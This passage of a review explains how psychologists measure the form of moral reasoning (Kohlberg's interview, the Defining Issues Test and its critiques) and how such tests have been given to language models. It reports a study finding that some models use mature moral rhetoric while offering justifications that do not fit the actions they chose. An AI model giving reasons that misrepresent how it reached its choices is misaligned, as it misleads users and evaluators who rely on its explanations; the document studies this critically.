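# Measuring the structure of moral reasoning in humans and language models

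## What does it mean to measure the form of moral reasoning rather than its conclusions?

Moral reasoning is how someone works out or defends an answer to a question of right and wrong. Researchers can study its conclusions, such as whether people approve of euthanasia, or its form, which is how people argue for whatever they conclude. Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, began measuring the form in the 1950s. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) describes how Kohlberg interviewed 72 boys from Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16, about a series of moral dilemmas and then classified the reasons they gave. In the 2020s researchers began asking language models, the programs behind chatbots, similar questions.

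Kohlberg's best-known dilemma concerns a man called Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A local druggist has discovered a drug that might save her. The radium in it costs him $200, and he charges $2,000 for a small dose. Heinz can borrow only about $1,000. He asks the druggist to lower the price or let him pay later. The druggist refuses, so Heinz breaks into the store and steals the drug. The dilemma is whether he should have stolen it.

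Kohlberg (1971), in *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*, cites a survey in which 75 per cent of a representative sample of American adults said the theft was wrong, though most of them added that they might do it. The figure shows how many people judged the theft wrong, but not why. Four short answers show how much that leaves out.

| | Heinz should steal the drug | Heinz should not steal the drug |
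|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from punishment | He asked first and it isn't a big theft, so nobody will punish him. | Stealing is bad, because you get punished for it. |
| Reasoning from what holds society together | Husbands have duties to their wives, and if people dropped such duties whenever they became costly, society would fall apart. | If everyone broke the law whenever he thought he had a good reason, there would be chaos. |

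Three of the answers paraphrase Crain's examples, and the one about a husband's duty was invented to complete the set. The columns give opposite verdicts, and each row gives a different kind of reasoning for both.

A position is the verdict that a person or model endorses, and a justification is the set of reasons stated in support of it. Structure, or form, is how the person or model selects, ranks, connects and applies considerations to reach or defend a position, whatever the position is. The table therefore contains two positions, four justifications and two structures. Justifications are stated, but a researcher has to infer the structure, and a short answer may not provide enough evidence. A young child and an adult may both say that the theft is against the law. When asked to say more, the child can add only that thieves go to jail, while the adult explains what laws do for a society.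 Kohlberg's interviewers therefore kept asking why. He sorted the answers into six ordered types of justification, which he called stages, from the avoidance of punishment (Stage 1) to universal principles (Stage 6). The rows of the table correspond to Stages 1 and 4.

### Values, correct verdicts and fluent prose

Kohlberg separated a person's values from the structure of his reasoning by following a single value, that of human life, through all six stages. Tommy, aged ten, would rather save many unimportant people than one important one, because between them they own more furniture. Richard said at sixteen that mercy killing destroys something sacred that God put into the person. At twenty-four he said that a human life has inherent value whether or not any particular individual values it. All three answers value life, but Kohlberg placed them at Stages 1, 4 and 6. Different reasons can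 also share a structure. Taiwanese boys told Kohlberg that a man should steal food for his starving wife because a funeral costs a lot, while boys in an Atayal village, where funerals mattered less, said that he needs her to cook. Both groups valued the wife's life for its practical benefit to her husband.

Nisan and Koriat (1989) argue that moral choice depends on content (norms, values and beliefs) as well as reasoning. A person's stage of moral reasoning correlates far from perfectly with his decisions, and the correlation does not hold for every dilemma. Predicting what a person will decide therefore requires measuring both reasoning and content.

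Structure is also different from correctness. A muddled argument can reach the correct verdict, and a single false belief, such as that the drug is known not to work, can lead a careful argument to the wrong one. Measuring structure is attractive largely because researchers can score an answer to a dilemma even when no one agrees on the verdict. Kohlberg's own theory, though, keeps form and verdict separate at the lower stages but not at the top. A Stage 6 reasoner is supposed to judge as if he did not know whether he would turn out to be Heinz, the wife or the druggist, and in Crain's summary, everyone who does this must agree that the wife should be saved.

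Mistaking eloquence for advanced moral reasoning is the confusion that matters most for language models, but it was first a problem in measuring people. Kohlberg warned against placing people at Stage 5 just because of their vocabulary. People at Stage 4 also talk about a right to life, but they think the right holds because their religion or group says so. Later researchers often replaced his interview with the Defining Issues Test, in which people rate and rank considerations they are given instead of producing their own. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?*, gave the test to intellectually gifted adolescents, who outscored college freshmen four to five years older. The adolescents may have reasoned ahead of their age, or the test may reward people who read well, and we can't tell which from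 the scores alone.

Language models make the problem worse because they produce polished prose on demand. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined moral explanations from 13 models and found that almost all used the language of Stages 5 and 6, regardless of the model's size or the wording of the request. Some models gave justifications that did not fit the actions they chose. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models acquire the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that precedes it in people. It attributes the habit to training, but concedes that the evidence for this is correlational. Asking readers which answers are good does not solve the problem. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that people can perceive models' moral justifications as equal to or better than those of professional ethicists. It also cites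 findings that the principles models state in the abstract can differ from their judgements of concrete cases. Readers who see only one well-written answer cannot notice such a gap.

### Six properties that go by the name of structure

Researchers have meant at least six things by the structure of moral reasoning:

- The stage of a justification is its place in Kohlberg's order of six types.
- Consistency in judging arguments is the degree to which a person rates arguments by the kind of reasoning in them, including arguments against his own position.
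- Complexity is the extent to which a text distinguishes several perspectives and connects them.
- The type and order of reasons are the kinds of consideration that a justification contains, such as duties, consequences or relationships, and the sequence in which they come.
- Coherence across choices is the degree to which verdicts on many cases fit one stable set of priorities.
- Coverage is the share of the relevant considerations, as experts have listed them, that an answer takes up.

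Stage, coherence, complexity and coverage are different properties, and there is no reason to expect a high score on one to mean a high score on the others. Someone who answers every dilemma by saying only that human rights come first may score high on stage and coherence but close to the bottom on complexity. Someone who sets out what Heinz, his wife, the druggist and the other patients each stand to gain, and then sides with whichever of them can benefit him most, shows complexity and coverage at a low stage.

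Tests of real systems show a similar split. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of tests given to models, reports that the 2023 model GPT-4 scored about as high as graduate students when Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) gave it the Defining Issues Test. Nunes and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's endorsement of abstract moral values with their judgements of concrete cases. In people, the abstract endorsements accounted for 17 to 38 per cent of the variation in the concrete judgements, compared with 1 to 10 per cent in the two models. GPT-4 therefore matched graduate students on one measure but fell well short of ordinary people on another, so a claim that a model "reasons well about morality" means little unless it specifies which property was measured.

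### Is a ranking of forms already a morality?

Sorting justifications into kinds requires few assumptions. The most serious objection to measuring form concerns ranking them, because the standard for a better form may already contain moral content. If appeals to principle score above appeals to loyalty, a person who thinks loyalty to his wife outranks any principle will get a low score for what he believes, however well he argues for it.

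The psychologist Carol Gilligan raised a version of this objection in 1982 against Kohlberg, her former mentor, whose original sample was all male. *Lifespan Development*, a textbook, gives an example of the reasoning she meant. Many girls and women say that Heinz should not steal the drug because he would go to jail, the couple would be separated, and his wife might die while he was still in jail. A scorer who follows Kohlberg's order would probably score this concern for staying together as Stage 3, below reasoning about law and rights. Gilligan claimed that it is a different way of reasoning and no less mature.

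Philosophers also objected to Kohlberg's scheme, whose highest stage he modelled on John Rawls's theory of justice. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) acknowledges that many of them came to regard it as too partisan toward Rawls to be credible. Emler and colleagues (1983) made a political version of this charge, arguing that the difference between conventional and principled reasoning among adults is really a difference in political ideology.

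Kohlberg tried to remove content from the measurement of moral reasoning. He spent the last decade of his life on a four-tier scoring system in which each tier holds some aspect of content constant before the scorer moves to the next. Under that system, even "law and order" is a mixture of content and structure. Rest and colleagues, who developed the Defining Issues Test, doubt that greater abstraction gets any closer to how the mind works. They would judge a definition of structure by whether it yields the expected range of scores and whether those scores explain anything. They also loosened the definition of post-conventional reasoning, the top of the scale and roughly Kohlberg's Stages 5 and 6, to include any reasoning that derives obligations from shared ideals open to scrutiny, which covers nearly all modern philosophers on both the left and the right.

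That largely answers the charge of favouring Rawls, but not the wider objection, because the looser definition still excludes Nietzsche and any religious ethics that bases obligation on knowing God's will. Someone who believes that a divine command needs no further scrutiny cannot reach the top of the ranking without giving up that belief, so the ranking is not neutral between them and their critics.

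A measure of the form of moral reasoning should give the same score to matched arguments for and against the same act. People with rival outlooks should be able to score high while keeping their outlook. The ranking should also rest on something other than the scorer's taste, and Rest's early studies, which Crain describes, offer a little evidence on this point. Adolescents understood arguments from lower stages but disliked them, and preferred the highest-stage argument they heard, even when they did not fully understand it. This is evidence about how people rank arguments, but it cannot prove that their ranking is right.

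Finally, the score should carry information that a person's positions do not. Narvaez, Getz and colleagues (1999) tested this in *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*. Scores on the Defining Issues Test correlate with liberal political attitudes, usually between .40 and .60 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The study predicted the opinions of 96 members of two Minnesota churches, one liberal and one conservative, on issues such as abortion and free speech. Its three predictors were political identity, religious fundamentalism and the test score. Each added predictive information that the other two lacked, and together they accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in opinions. The pattern held in a second sample of 62 students.

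This is good evidence that the test measures more than political views. It is weaker evidence that the test is neutral, because high scores on the opinion questionnaire mean support for civil liberties, and a test with some liberal content would also predict that support.

### Reliability and validity

These disputes raise two questions that apply to any test, whether its scores are reliable and whether they are valid. Scoring is reliable if it gives much the same result when someone repeats it or when someone else does it. For example, two raters might each assign a stage to the same ten answers about Heinz, agree on nine of them, and give nearly the same stages a month later. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the property it is meant to capture. If both raters were only looking for the phrase "human rights", they would agree just as often,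 but a child who had picked up the phrase from television would score near the top. The scores would be reliable but have hardly any validity, because they would measure vocabulary rather than moral reasoning.

Kohlberg had a milder version of this problem. Independent judges agreed well when they scored his interviews, but he still came to think that his first scoring manual, of 1958, relied too heavily on the content of the answers and so partly measured the wrong thing. For the Defining Issues Test, Narvaez and colleagues put the correlation between people's scores on two occasions at roughly .70 to .90 in mixed samples, which is respectable but isn't evidence for or against Emler's objection.

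The *Psychometrics Primer* ties reliability to a particular sample and validity to a particular context of use, so neither is a fixed property of the test. Reliability and validity figures from American students therefore do not carry over to a language model. Showing that a test relates to the property it measures in the same way in both groups (measurement invariance) requires separate evidence.

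### How a language model comes to give an answer

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is given the text so far. To answer the Heinz question, it selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The selection is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The model learns these likelihoods in training, first by predicting a large amount of text, which may well include textbook accounts of Heinz and the six stages. Post-training then shapes how it answers, often through feedback from people or other AI systems about which answers are better. If that feedback favors answers that mention rights and dignity, the model will mention them more often, and this alone could raise its apparent stage.

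Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before the answer. The model generates each new piece of text from what it has already written, so this reasoning can affect the verdict, unlike reasons that a researcher requests afterward. Because a single study may collect thousands of answers, researchers often use a second language model, called an LLM judge, to assign the stage or apply the list of criteria. An LLM judge needs the same checks as a human rater. It may also have learned from much the same text and feedback as the model it scores, so the two could favor the same phrases.

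## How did psychologists measure stages of moral reasoning in people?

Psychologists have measured stages of moral reasoning mainly with Kohlberg's interview and the Defining Issues Test (DIT), a questionnaire that James Rest, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published in 1974. Both start from Kohlberg's six stages, which fall into three levels.

| Level | Stage | What makes an act right | Sample reason about Heinz |
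|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional | 1. Obedience and punishment | Authorities allow it | Stealing is bad, and thieves go to jail. |
| | 2. Individual interest and exchange | It serves one's interests or is a fair deal | He can steal the drug if he wants his wife to live, but he needn't if he would rather marry someone younger. |
| Conventional | 3. Good relationships | It shows good motives and care for people close by | A decent husband would not stand by while his wife died. |
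| | 4. Social order | It keeps up the rules that society depends on | He meant well, but society needs laws that bind everyone. |
| Post-conventional | 5. Social contract and rights | It respects rights that any good society would protect | Life matters more than property, so he should do it even for a stranger. |
| | 6. Universal principles | Everyone affected could accept it, whichever position they held | Even the druggist would put life first if he might turn out to be the wife. |

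The sample reasons condense examples from Crain. The Stage 6 reason is Kohlberg's account of how an ideal reasoner would think, not an answer someone gave him.

The same consideration can appear at several stages, so a scorer has to identify how each person uses it in the argument. People at Stage 1 take punishment as proof that the act was wrong, while people at Stage 2 see it only as a risk. One boy, for example, thought that Heinz might need his wife at home to look after the children, but that he might also get more years in prison than he could stand. People at Stages 5 and 6 both appeal to rights and justice, but those at Stage 5 hesitate to break the law because they see laws as agreements that people should change democratically. Those at Stage 6 believe, as Martin Luther King did, that justice can require people to disobey an unjust law.

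### Kohlberg's interview

In Kohlberg's Moral Judgment Interview, the interviewer presents a dilemma such as Heinz's and asks what Heinz should do and why. The interviewer then asks follow-up questions, such as whether Heinz had a right to steal the drug, whether he violated the druggist's rights, and what sentence a judge should give him. Questions like these show how widely the person applies a reason. If someone says that Heinz should steal the drug because he loves his wife, the interviewer can ask about a husband who doesn't love his wife. People at Stage 3 often reply that any husband should still save his wife. One young man at Stage 5 said that Heinz should save even a stranger, because valuing life means valuing any life. The interviewer then presents other dilemmas to get a wider sample of the person's reasoning.

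The scorer first breaks the transcript into separate reasons. Suppose someone says that a good husband would not let his wife die. Under the final version of the manual, which Kohlberg's group published in 1987, the scorer files this reason under "life" because it supports saving her. The scorer then notes the value it invokes (the bond between husband and wife) and why that value matters (a good person honours it). Finally, the scorer compares the reason with the sample reasons in the manual and assigns it to Stage 3. The earlier steps ensure that the scorer compares a reason for saving the wife with other reasons for saving her, rather than with reasons for obeying the law.

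The scorer then combines the stages of all the matched reasons. Suppose that, after weighting, 60 per cent of a person's reasons are at Stage 3 and 40 per cent at Stage 4. The average is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. Multiplying by 100 gives a moral maturity score of 340, on a scale from 100 to 500. The scorer also assigns the person an overall stage, here 3/4, because both stages account for a substantial share of the reasons.

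The scale stops at 500 because Kohlberg dropped Stage 6 from the manual. He and his colleagues had not found people who consistently reasoned at that stage, and he concluded that his dilemmas could not distinguish it from Stage 5. He scored all post-conventional answers as Stage 5 and called Stage 6 a theoretical stage. This is awkward for his theory, which defines the lower stages by their distance from Stage 6.

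### Do people move through the stages in order?

Kohlberg thought people advance to the next stage when an argument exposes a problem that their present way of reasoning can't solve. Crain imagines a man who says everyone should obey the law because social organization depends on it. A woman answers that Nazi Germany was well organized too. The man then needs a way to judge whole societies, which Stage 5 reasoning would give him. If each stage solves problems that the previous one left open, people should go through the stages in order, without skipping any or slipping back.

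Anne Colby, Kohlberg, John Gibbs and Marcus Lieberman tested this in *A longitudinal study of moral judgment* (1983). They followed 58 boys, aged 10, 13 or 16 at the start, for 20 years and interviewed them every three or four years. Different scorers agreed closely, with correlations above .90. No participant skipped a stage, and participants dropped to a lower one in only about one in twenty comparisons between successive interviews. Scoring error alone would be expected to produce a few such drops.

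This is strong evidence that the reasons these boys gave changed in a regular order. It is weaker evidence that all people develop this way, because the participants were all male and from the same country. Kohlberg had also changed his scheme in response to earlier analyses, in which some participants had seemed to regress, often around the time they entered college. He proposed a transitional stage between Stages 4 and 5, whose scepticism about society's rules is easy to mistake for the relativism of Stage 2, rather than accepting that people sometimes move backwards. There may be good reasons for that distinction, but finding the expected order is weaker evidence if the scoring was refined until that order appeared than if it was fixed in advance. For a related reason, Rest and colleagues object to judging a measure mainly by whether it yields step-by-step progress.

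### Does a person have one stage?

Kohlberg also claimed that each stage is a "structured whole", meaning that it organizes a person's moral thinking in general. Someone who reasons at Stage 4 about Heinz should therefore reason at about Stage 4 about other dilemmas. The claim matters for measurement because it would justify calling someone "a Stage 4 person" based on a few stories. The 1983 study supported it, finding that most of a participant's reasons usually fell at a single stage and nearly all the rest at a neighbouring one.

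Dennis Krebs and Kathy Denton (2005) reviewed evidence that reasoning varies more than this when the problems are more ordinary. People tended to give lower-stage reasons about drunk driving or a business deal than about Kohlberg's dilemmas. This makes sense because hardly anyone has a personal stake in what Heinz does, and the story encourages respondents to philosophize, while someone deciding whether to drive home after a party has their own convenience to consider. Krebs and Denton proposed replacing Kohlberg's approach with a more pragmatic one, based on how people use moral judgements in everyday social life.

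Gibbs (2006), one of the four researchers behind the longitudinal study, replied that this was premature at best. He granted that Krebs and Denton had raised legitimate questions, and that many researchers in Kohlberg's tradition already found his model inadequate. The two sets of findings are also easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests, because Kohlberg's dilemmas resemble one another. Each presents a conflict between recognized values, and the people answering have nothing to gain from their answers. A person could reason consistently across all the dilemmas and still reason differently about a decision involving his own car. A stage score from the interview is therefore best read as describing how someone reasons about hypothetical conflicts.

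Rest and colleagues gave up the idea that a person is at a single stage. They compared Kohlberg's model to a staircase, on which a person stands on one step at a time. They preferred the psychologist Robert Siegler's model of overlapping waves, in which people have several ways of thinking at once and development changes how often they use each. On this view, researchers should ask how much a person uses each kind of reasoning, not which stage the person is at.

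### From giving reasons to recognizing them

Kohlberg distrusted Rest's questionnaire, the DIT. He teased researchers who used it that it reminded him of alchemy, because it seemed to measure moral reasoning without anyone having to analyse what people said. In *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999), which introduced the second version of the test, Rest's group concedes that the DIT began as a "quick and dirty" way to assess Kohlberg's stages, but they came to think that Kohlberg's interview had a deeper problem.

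An interview can reveal how people reason only if they know how they reason and can put it into words. Rest and colleagues doubt both. A three-year-old follows rules of grammar she can't state, and adults may likewise judge by moral ideas they can't articulate. Rest and colleagues also point out that Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like John Rawls in his reports, while Gilligan's sounded like feminists in hers. The researchers may have selected quotations that suited their theories, or the interviewees may have repeated ideas from the psychology of the day. Either way, citing the quotations as evidence for those theories would be circular.

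Recognizing an idea is also easier than producing it. Someone who can't recall a telephone number may still pick it out of a list. Rest and colleagues use this difference to explain why interviews find so little post-conventional reasoning in any country while the DIT finds it fairly often. But the gap may also arise because people pick sophisticated considerations that sound right without being able to use them in an argument.

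In the DIT, the respondent reads a dilemma and answers that the character should act, should not act, or "can't decide". The respondent then rates the importance of 12 issue statements on a five-point scale and ranks the four most important. Most of the statements were written to represent a particular stage. For the Heinz story, they include whether the community's laws are going to be upheld and whether it isn't natural for a loving husband to care enough to steal. The statements are questions or fragments, so the respondent has to supply the rest of the argument. Rest and colleagues think a statement will seem important to respondents if it makes sense to them and fits a way of thinking they already prefer.

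The P score measures how much importance a person gives to post-conventional statements. The top-ranked statement earns 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1, for a total of 10. If only the first- and third-ranked statements are post-conventional, they earn 4 + 2 = 6 of the 10 points, so the score for that story is

P = 10 × (4 + 2) = 60.

The original test has six stories, for a total of 60 points. Someone who gives 27 of them to post-conventional statements gets a P score of 100 × 27/60 = 45. The score depends on which four statements a person chooses for each story and how they rank them, not on whether they would steal the drug in Heinz's place.

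### Three schemas and a second score

Rest's group eventually replaced the six stages with three schemas, which are general patterns of knowledge that people use to make sense of new situations.

- The Personal Interests schema combines Stages 2 and 3. It justifies a decision by what the people in the story, or those close to them, stand to gain or lose.
- The Maintaining Norms schema comes from Stage 4. It treats established rules and roles as necessary for strangers to cooperate, and requires everyone to follow them.
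- The Postconventional schema combines Stages 5 and 6. It treats rules as arrangements that people can criticize and change in the light of ideals they could share.

Stage 1 has no schema because the test requires the reading level of a 12-year-old, and Rest's group assumes that people who can read at that level are past Stage 1.

The P score uses people's rankings of the statements but not their ratings. Suppose Ana and Ben both get a P score of 60. Ana rates nearly all the Personal Interests statements as unimportant, while Ben rates almost everything as important. The first part of the N2 index, which Rest's group introduced in 1997, is close to the P score. The second part measures how much higher someone rates post-conventional statements than Personal Interests ones. Ana would get the higher N2 score because she both prefers the post-conventional statements and rejects the Personal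 Interests ones.

Rest's group found that N2 did better than P across a set of seven reliability and validity criteria. When they wrote new stories and statements for DIT2, they found that most of the improvement came from the new methods of analysis rather than the new material. This is reassuring because it means the results do not depend on Heinz or any other particular story. But N2 still reduces a mixture of schemas to one number, so two people with very different mixtures can get the same score.

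Rest and colleagues sorted people by the schema they favored and how strongly they favored it. In more than 40,000 questionnaires, every group used all three schemas to some extent, even the groups with the clearest preference. The groups formed a developmental order that correlated in the .50s with education and in the .40s with age. The researchers report that people with one dominant schema found the test easier, judging partly by how often they answered "can't decide". The researchers would expect this if the dominant schema gave people a consistent standard to apply.

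It is less certain whether the statements themselves form the order that the theory predicts. *Stages of moral judgment development* fitted a statistical model to 55,319 cases and found that the order of the stages matched the theory well. In *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein found no clear order among 234 people. The larger study deserves more weight, but the smaller one repeated an earlier study with a more representative group of adults, and the earlier result disappeared. The order may therefore depend partly on which adults take the test.

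### Catching people who choose by style

When a test asks people to recognize good reasons, they may choose whatever sounds impressive. Rest therefore included statements that sound lofty but mean nothing. An invented example is "whether the essence of healing transcends the totality of ownership". Someone who ranks several of these highly is probably responding to their style rather than their meaning, so researchers discard that person's questionnaire. They also check whether the rankings fit the ratings, since someone who rates a statement as unimportant and then ranks it first may not have been paying attention.

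These checks typically removed over 10 per cent of the sample in studies that used the original DIT, and Rest's group came to suspect that this was too many. DIT2 uses new checks that remove fewer people.

The meaningless statements can be used to identify people who cannot tell moral reasoning from pompous nonsense, but not people who have learned that educated people talk about rights and fair procedures. Someone who has learned this would reject the nonsense, choose the real post-conventional statements, and get a high score, even if they could not explain why a right matters.

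The strong relation between DIT scores and education is hard to interpret for the same reason. Education level accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores in samples that range from junior high school students to people with doctorates. Across a dozen studies of 755 college students, scores rose by about 0.8 standard deviations between the first year and the last, a large gain. Students may be learning to think about how a society should work, or learning which considerations their teachers take seriously.

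Other results make it unlikely that the test measures only academic vocabulary. In a review of more than 50 educational programmes, scores rose by 0.41 standard deviations in programmes built around discussing dilemmas and by 0.09 in comparison groups. Another review found that scores were statistically significantly related to 32 of 47 measures of helpful behaviour or good professional decisions. To answer the worry that Sanders and colleagues raised about gifted adolescents, Rest and colleagues also cite a review of more than 20 studies in which DIT scores carried information that verbal ability and general intelligence did not. Reading ability may still affect scores, but it can't account for everything they predict.

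### Does the test reward liberal politics?

Emler and colleagues (1983) tested their political objection by asking students to take the DIT as themselves and then as someone with different political views. Conservative students raised their P scores when they answered as a radical would.

This result is surprising under Kohlberg's theory. If people score low because they have not yet developed post-conventional reasoning, they should not be able to use it when asked. But the conservative students apparently already knew which statements a radical would choose, which suggests that their lower scores reflected what they agreed with rather than what they could understand.

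Emler, Palmer-Canton and St James published a follow-up in 1998, and Rest's group replied in *What does the DIT measure?* (Thoma, Barnett and colleagues, 1999). They accept that moral and political reasoning overlap, and that people's scores change when researchers have them approach the test differently. But they argue that this change is no direct evidence about validity, because being able to imitate someone else does not show what people's answers measure when they speak for themselves. A personality test that job applicants can fake may still describe people who answer it honestly. Rest's group thinks a better check is whether ordinary scores predict things that political identity does not. The study of two Minnesota churches found that they do.

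Rest and colleagues also argue that moral reasoning and political views are distinct even though they are correlated, as height and weight are. A person can hold left-wing or right-wing views in a crude or a sophisticated form. They cite Senator Joseph McCarthy's anticommunism in the 1950s and the political correctness of the 1980s as right-wing and left-wing movements that critics have accused of injustice. Still, they expect people who move from Maintaining Norms to Postconventional thinking to defer less to authority and usually to find liberal positions more appealing.

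Their reply defends the DIT as a predictor, but it does not justify treating a low P score as a lack of ability. They say the test measures which schema a person prefers. A conservative may understand the argument from individual rights and still rank public order above it, because he thinks rights are worth little where order has collapsed. His P score will be as low as that of someone who never understood the argument. Scores on separate tests of how well people comprehend moral arguments correlate with DIT scores in the .60s, so people who score high on one usually score high on the other, but many could still understand more than they endorse. Georg Lind, a German psychologist, designed his own test partly to measure competence separately from such preferences.

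### Does it undervalue care?

On the whole, women do not score lower than men on measures of moral reasoning, although Gilligan's claim that Kohlberg's stages rank women's typical way of reasoning too low implies that they should. Lawrence Walker reviewed studies of Kohlberg's stages in 1984 and found no significant sex difference in the great majority of samples. Stephen Thoma's 1986 review of the DIT, which Rest and colleagues cite, found that sex accounted for less than 0.5 per cent of the variation in scores, and that education was 250 times more powerful as a predictor.

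Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde (2000) combined studies that measured the kinds of reasons people gave rather than their stages. Women appealed to care more than men did, by 0.28 standard deviations, and men appealed to justice more than women did, by 0.19. Both differences are small, and the two groups overlap heavily. Gilligan was right that people use both kinds of reasoning, but a person's sex is a poor predictor of which kind they will use.

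Equal averages do not show that the scale treats care fairly, because a scale that undervalued care would undervalue it in men as well. This part of the objection applies more strongly to the DIT than to Kohlberg's interview. Kohlberg at least put love and loyalty a stage above self-interest, while the DIT puts all three in the Personal Interests schema, so Heinz's affection for his wife counts as the same kind of reason as his fear of prison. N2 also gives a lower score to someone who rates such reasons as important, even if he rates the post-conventional ones highly too.

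Rest and colleagues defend the combined category because Stage 2 and Stage 3 statements cluster statistically in the answers of adolescents and adults, who tend to see both as ways of thinking they have outgrown. They also limit the test's purpose by distinguishing "macromorality", which concerns laws, institutions and cooperation among strangers, from "micromorality", which concerns how people treat those they deal with face to face. Impartiality is a virtue in macromorality, while loyalty and special care are virtues in micromorality. They think Kohlberg's approach is more useful for macromorality. Someone who values care can still reason post-conventionally if he defends it as an ideal for organizing society, for instance by arguing that every sick person should have access to treatment. But someone who has thought hard about what he owes his dying wife, and very little about the purpose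 of laws, will probably get a low score.

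## What happens when stage tests are given to language models?

Most chatbots tested since 2023 score at least as high as average adults on stage tests, and some score as high as graduate students. But the same model's score can change greatly with the story, the language or the study. Some researchers have given models the DIT, in which the model ranks prewritten considerations. Others have asked models to write an answer to a dilemma and then assigned a stage to the answer.

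### The first questionnaire scores

*Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (Han, 2023) reports one of the earliest results, from a short version of the DIT. ChatGPT answered eight questions about each of three dilemmas. For each question, it picked the most important of three reasons, one from each of Rest's schemas. It chose the post-conventional reason in 11 of the 24 questions, for a P score of 45.83 (100 × 11/24). That score put it at the 40th percentile of a sample of 1,596 undergraduates, whose median was 50.00.

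A single run of 24 questions is weak evidence. Someone choosing at random would pick 8 post-conventional reasons on average, and would pick 11 or more about one time in seven.

ChatGPT had first answered that a woman should report an escaped prisoner to the police, and gave reasons about upholding the law. In a follow-up, Han asked it to draw the moral lessons from Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail* and reconsider the dilemma in light of them. ChatGPT reversed its verdict and wrote about rehabilitation and balancing justice with mercy. Kohlberg thought that people take years to move from Stage 4 to Stage 5, but ChatGPT's answers did so within one conversation. Emler's conservative students had also raised their scores on request, by answering as a radical would. In both cases, the first score reflected the reasoning that the instructions brought out, which may not be the most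 advanced reasoning available.

Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*. They gave seven models five of the six original DIT stories and four new ones, which the models could not have seen in training. In one new story, a software engineer must choose between fixing a bug that endangers customers' privacy and officiating at his best friend's wedding. Models sometimes favour an option because of its place in a list, so the researchers presented each story in 48 versions that ordered the statements and verdicts differently.

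Three or four of the 12 statements in each story are post-conventional, so random rankings would give an average P score of 30.56. GPT-3 averaged 29.84, and it often just picked statements 1, 3, 5 and 7. GPT-4 averaged 55.68, and the other five models fell in between. For people, Tanmay and colleagues cite scores of about 20 in junior high school, 30 in senior high school, 40 to 46 among college students and average adults, and 53 to 63 among graduate students. GPT-4's score falls in the last range, which is the basis for comparing it with a graduate student.

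Memorization does not explain GPT-4's result, because the model averaged 55.6 on the five old stories and 55.8 on the four new ones. But its scores on single stories ranged from 87 for one about a principal who might shut down a student newspaper to 31 for the escaped prisoner, where random ranking would give 25. Without the newspaper story, its average would be 51.8, just below the graduate range. The students' average might also change without it, but a result that depends this much on one story out of nine is weak evidence of the level a model has reached.

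### Scores in other languages

Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, gave the same nine stories to three models in six languages. These are the average P scores:

| Language | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.7 | 48.1 | 48.9 |
| Spanish | 54.1 | 51.2 | 40.7 |
| Russian | 53.3 | 42.3 | 40.6 |
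| Chinese | 49.4 | 45.3 | 36.2 |
| Swahili | 47.4 | 39.1 | 30.3 |
| Hindi | 42.4 | 25.6 | no score |

ChatGPT did no better than chance in Hindi. Low scores in Hindi and Swahili are better evidence of poor comprehension than of a preference for lower-stage reasons, because models learn from far less text in these languages than in English, and the DIT works only for respondents who can read the statements well. The researchers also used machine translation for the stories and the answers, although native speakers checked the stories.

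The Russian results are more useful because comprehension was less of a problem. GPT-4's reasoning scored similarly in English and Russian, with P scores only 2.4 points apart, but its verdicts differed more between these two languages than between English and the others. By contrast, in a story about whether to hire a minority candidate in a prejudiced community, the models tended to favour hiring him in every language, but mostly ranked Personal Interests considerations highest.

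### Why two studies can rate the same model differently

*Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas* reports scores on the newer DIT2 for seven chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest P score, 72, and ChatGPT-3.5 the lowest, 18. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both scored 44.

Han and Chua (2026), in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, gave the DIT2 to four models ten times each in August 2025. ChatGPT 5 averaged 63.80, Claude 4 63.00, ChatGPT 4o 59.40 and Claude 4.1 57.60. All four clearly preferred the Postconventional schema in every run. Their scores varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 1.1 to 2.9 points.

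GPT-4o scored 44 in one study and 59 in another on the same test. The gap is about five times the standard deviation Han and Chua found across ten runs of that model. Repeated runs show how much the score varies by chance under one procedure, but not how much it would change with different prompts or a different release of the model. Han and Chua suggest that more frequent alignment adjustments might explain why Claude 4.1 scored 5.4 points below Claude 4. They did not test this, and the drop is much smaller than the gap between the two GPT-4o scores.

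The human benchmarks conflict as well. *Exploring Large Language Models' Responses* puts typical graduate-level scores at 38.5 to 42.3, far below the 53 to 63 that Tanmay and colleagues cite. A model that scores 44 is above graduate level by the first benchmark but only at the level of an average adult by the second. "Graduate level" means little unless the researcher specifies which graduates took which version of the test.

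### Assigning stages to written answers

A model that takes the DIT only has to choose among statements. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* instead had 13 models write their own answers to six dilemmas: Heinz, the trolley problem, an overcrowded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. Three prompts were used, asking for just an answer, for step-by-step reasoning, or for a response as a moral philosopher. Three answers for each combination of model, dilemma and prompt should give 702 answers (13 × 6 × 3 × 3), and the study reports more than 600. An LLM judge then assigned each answer a Kohlberg stage.

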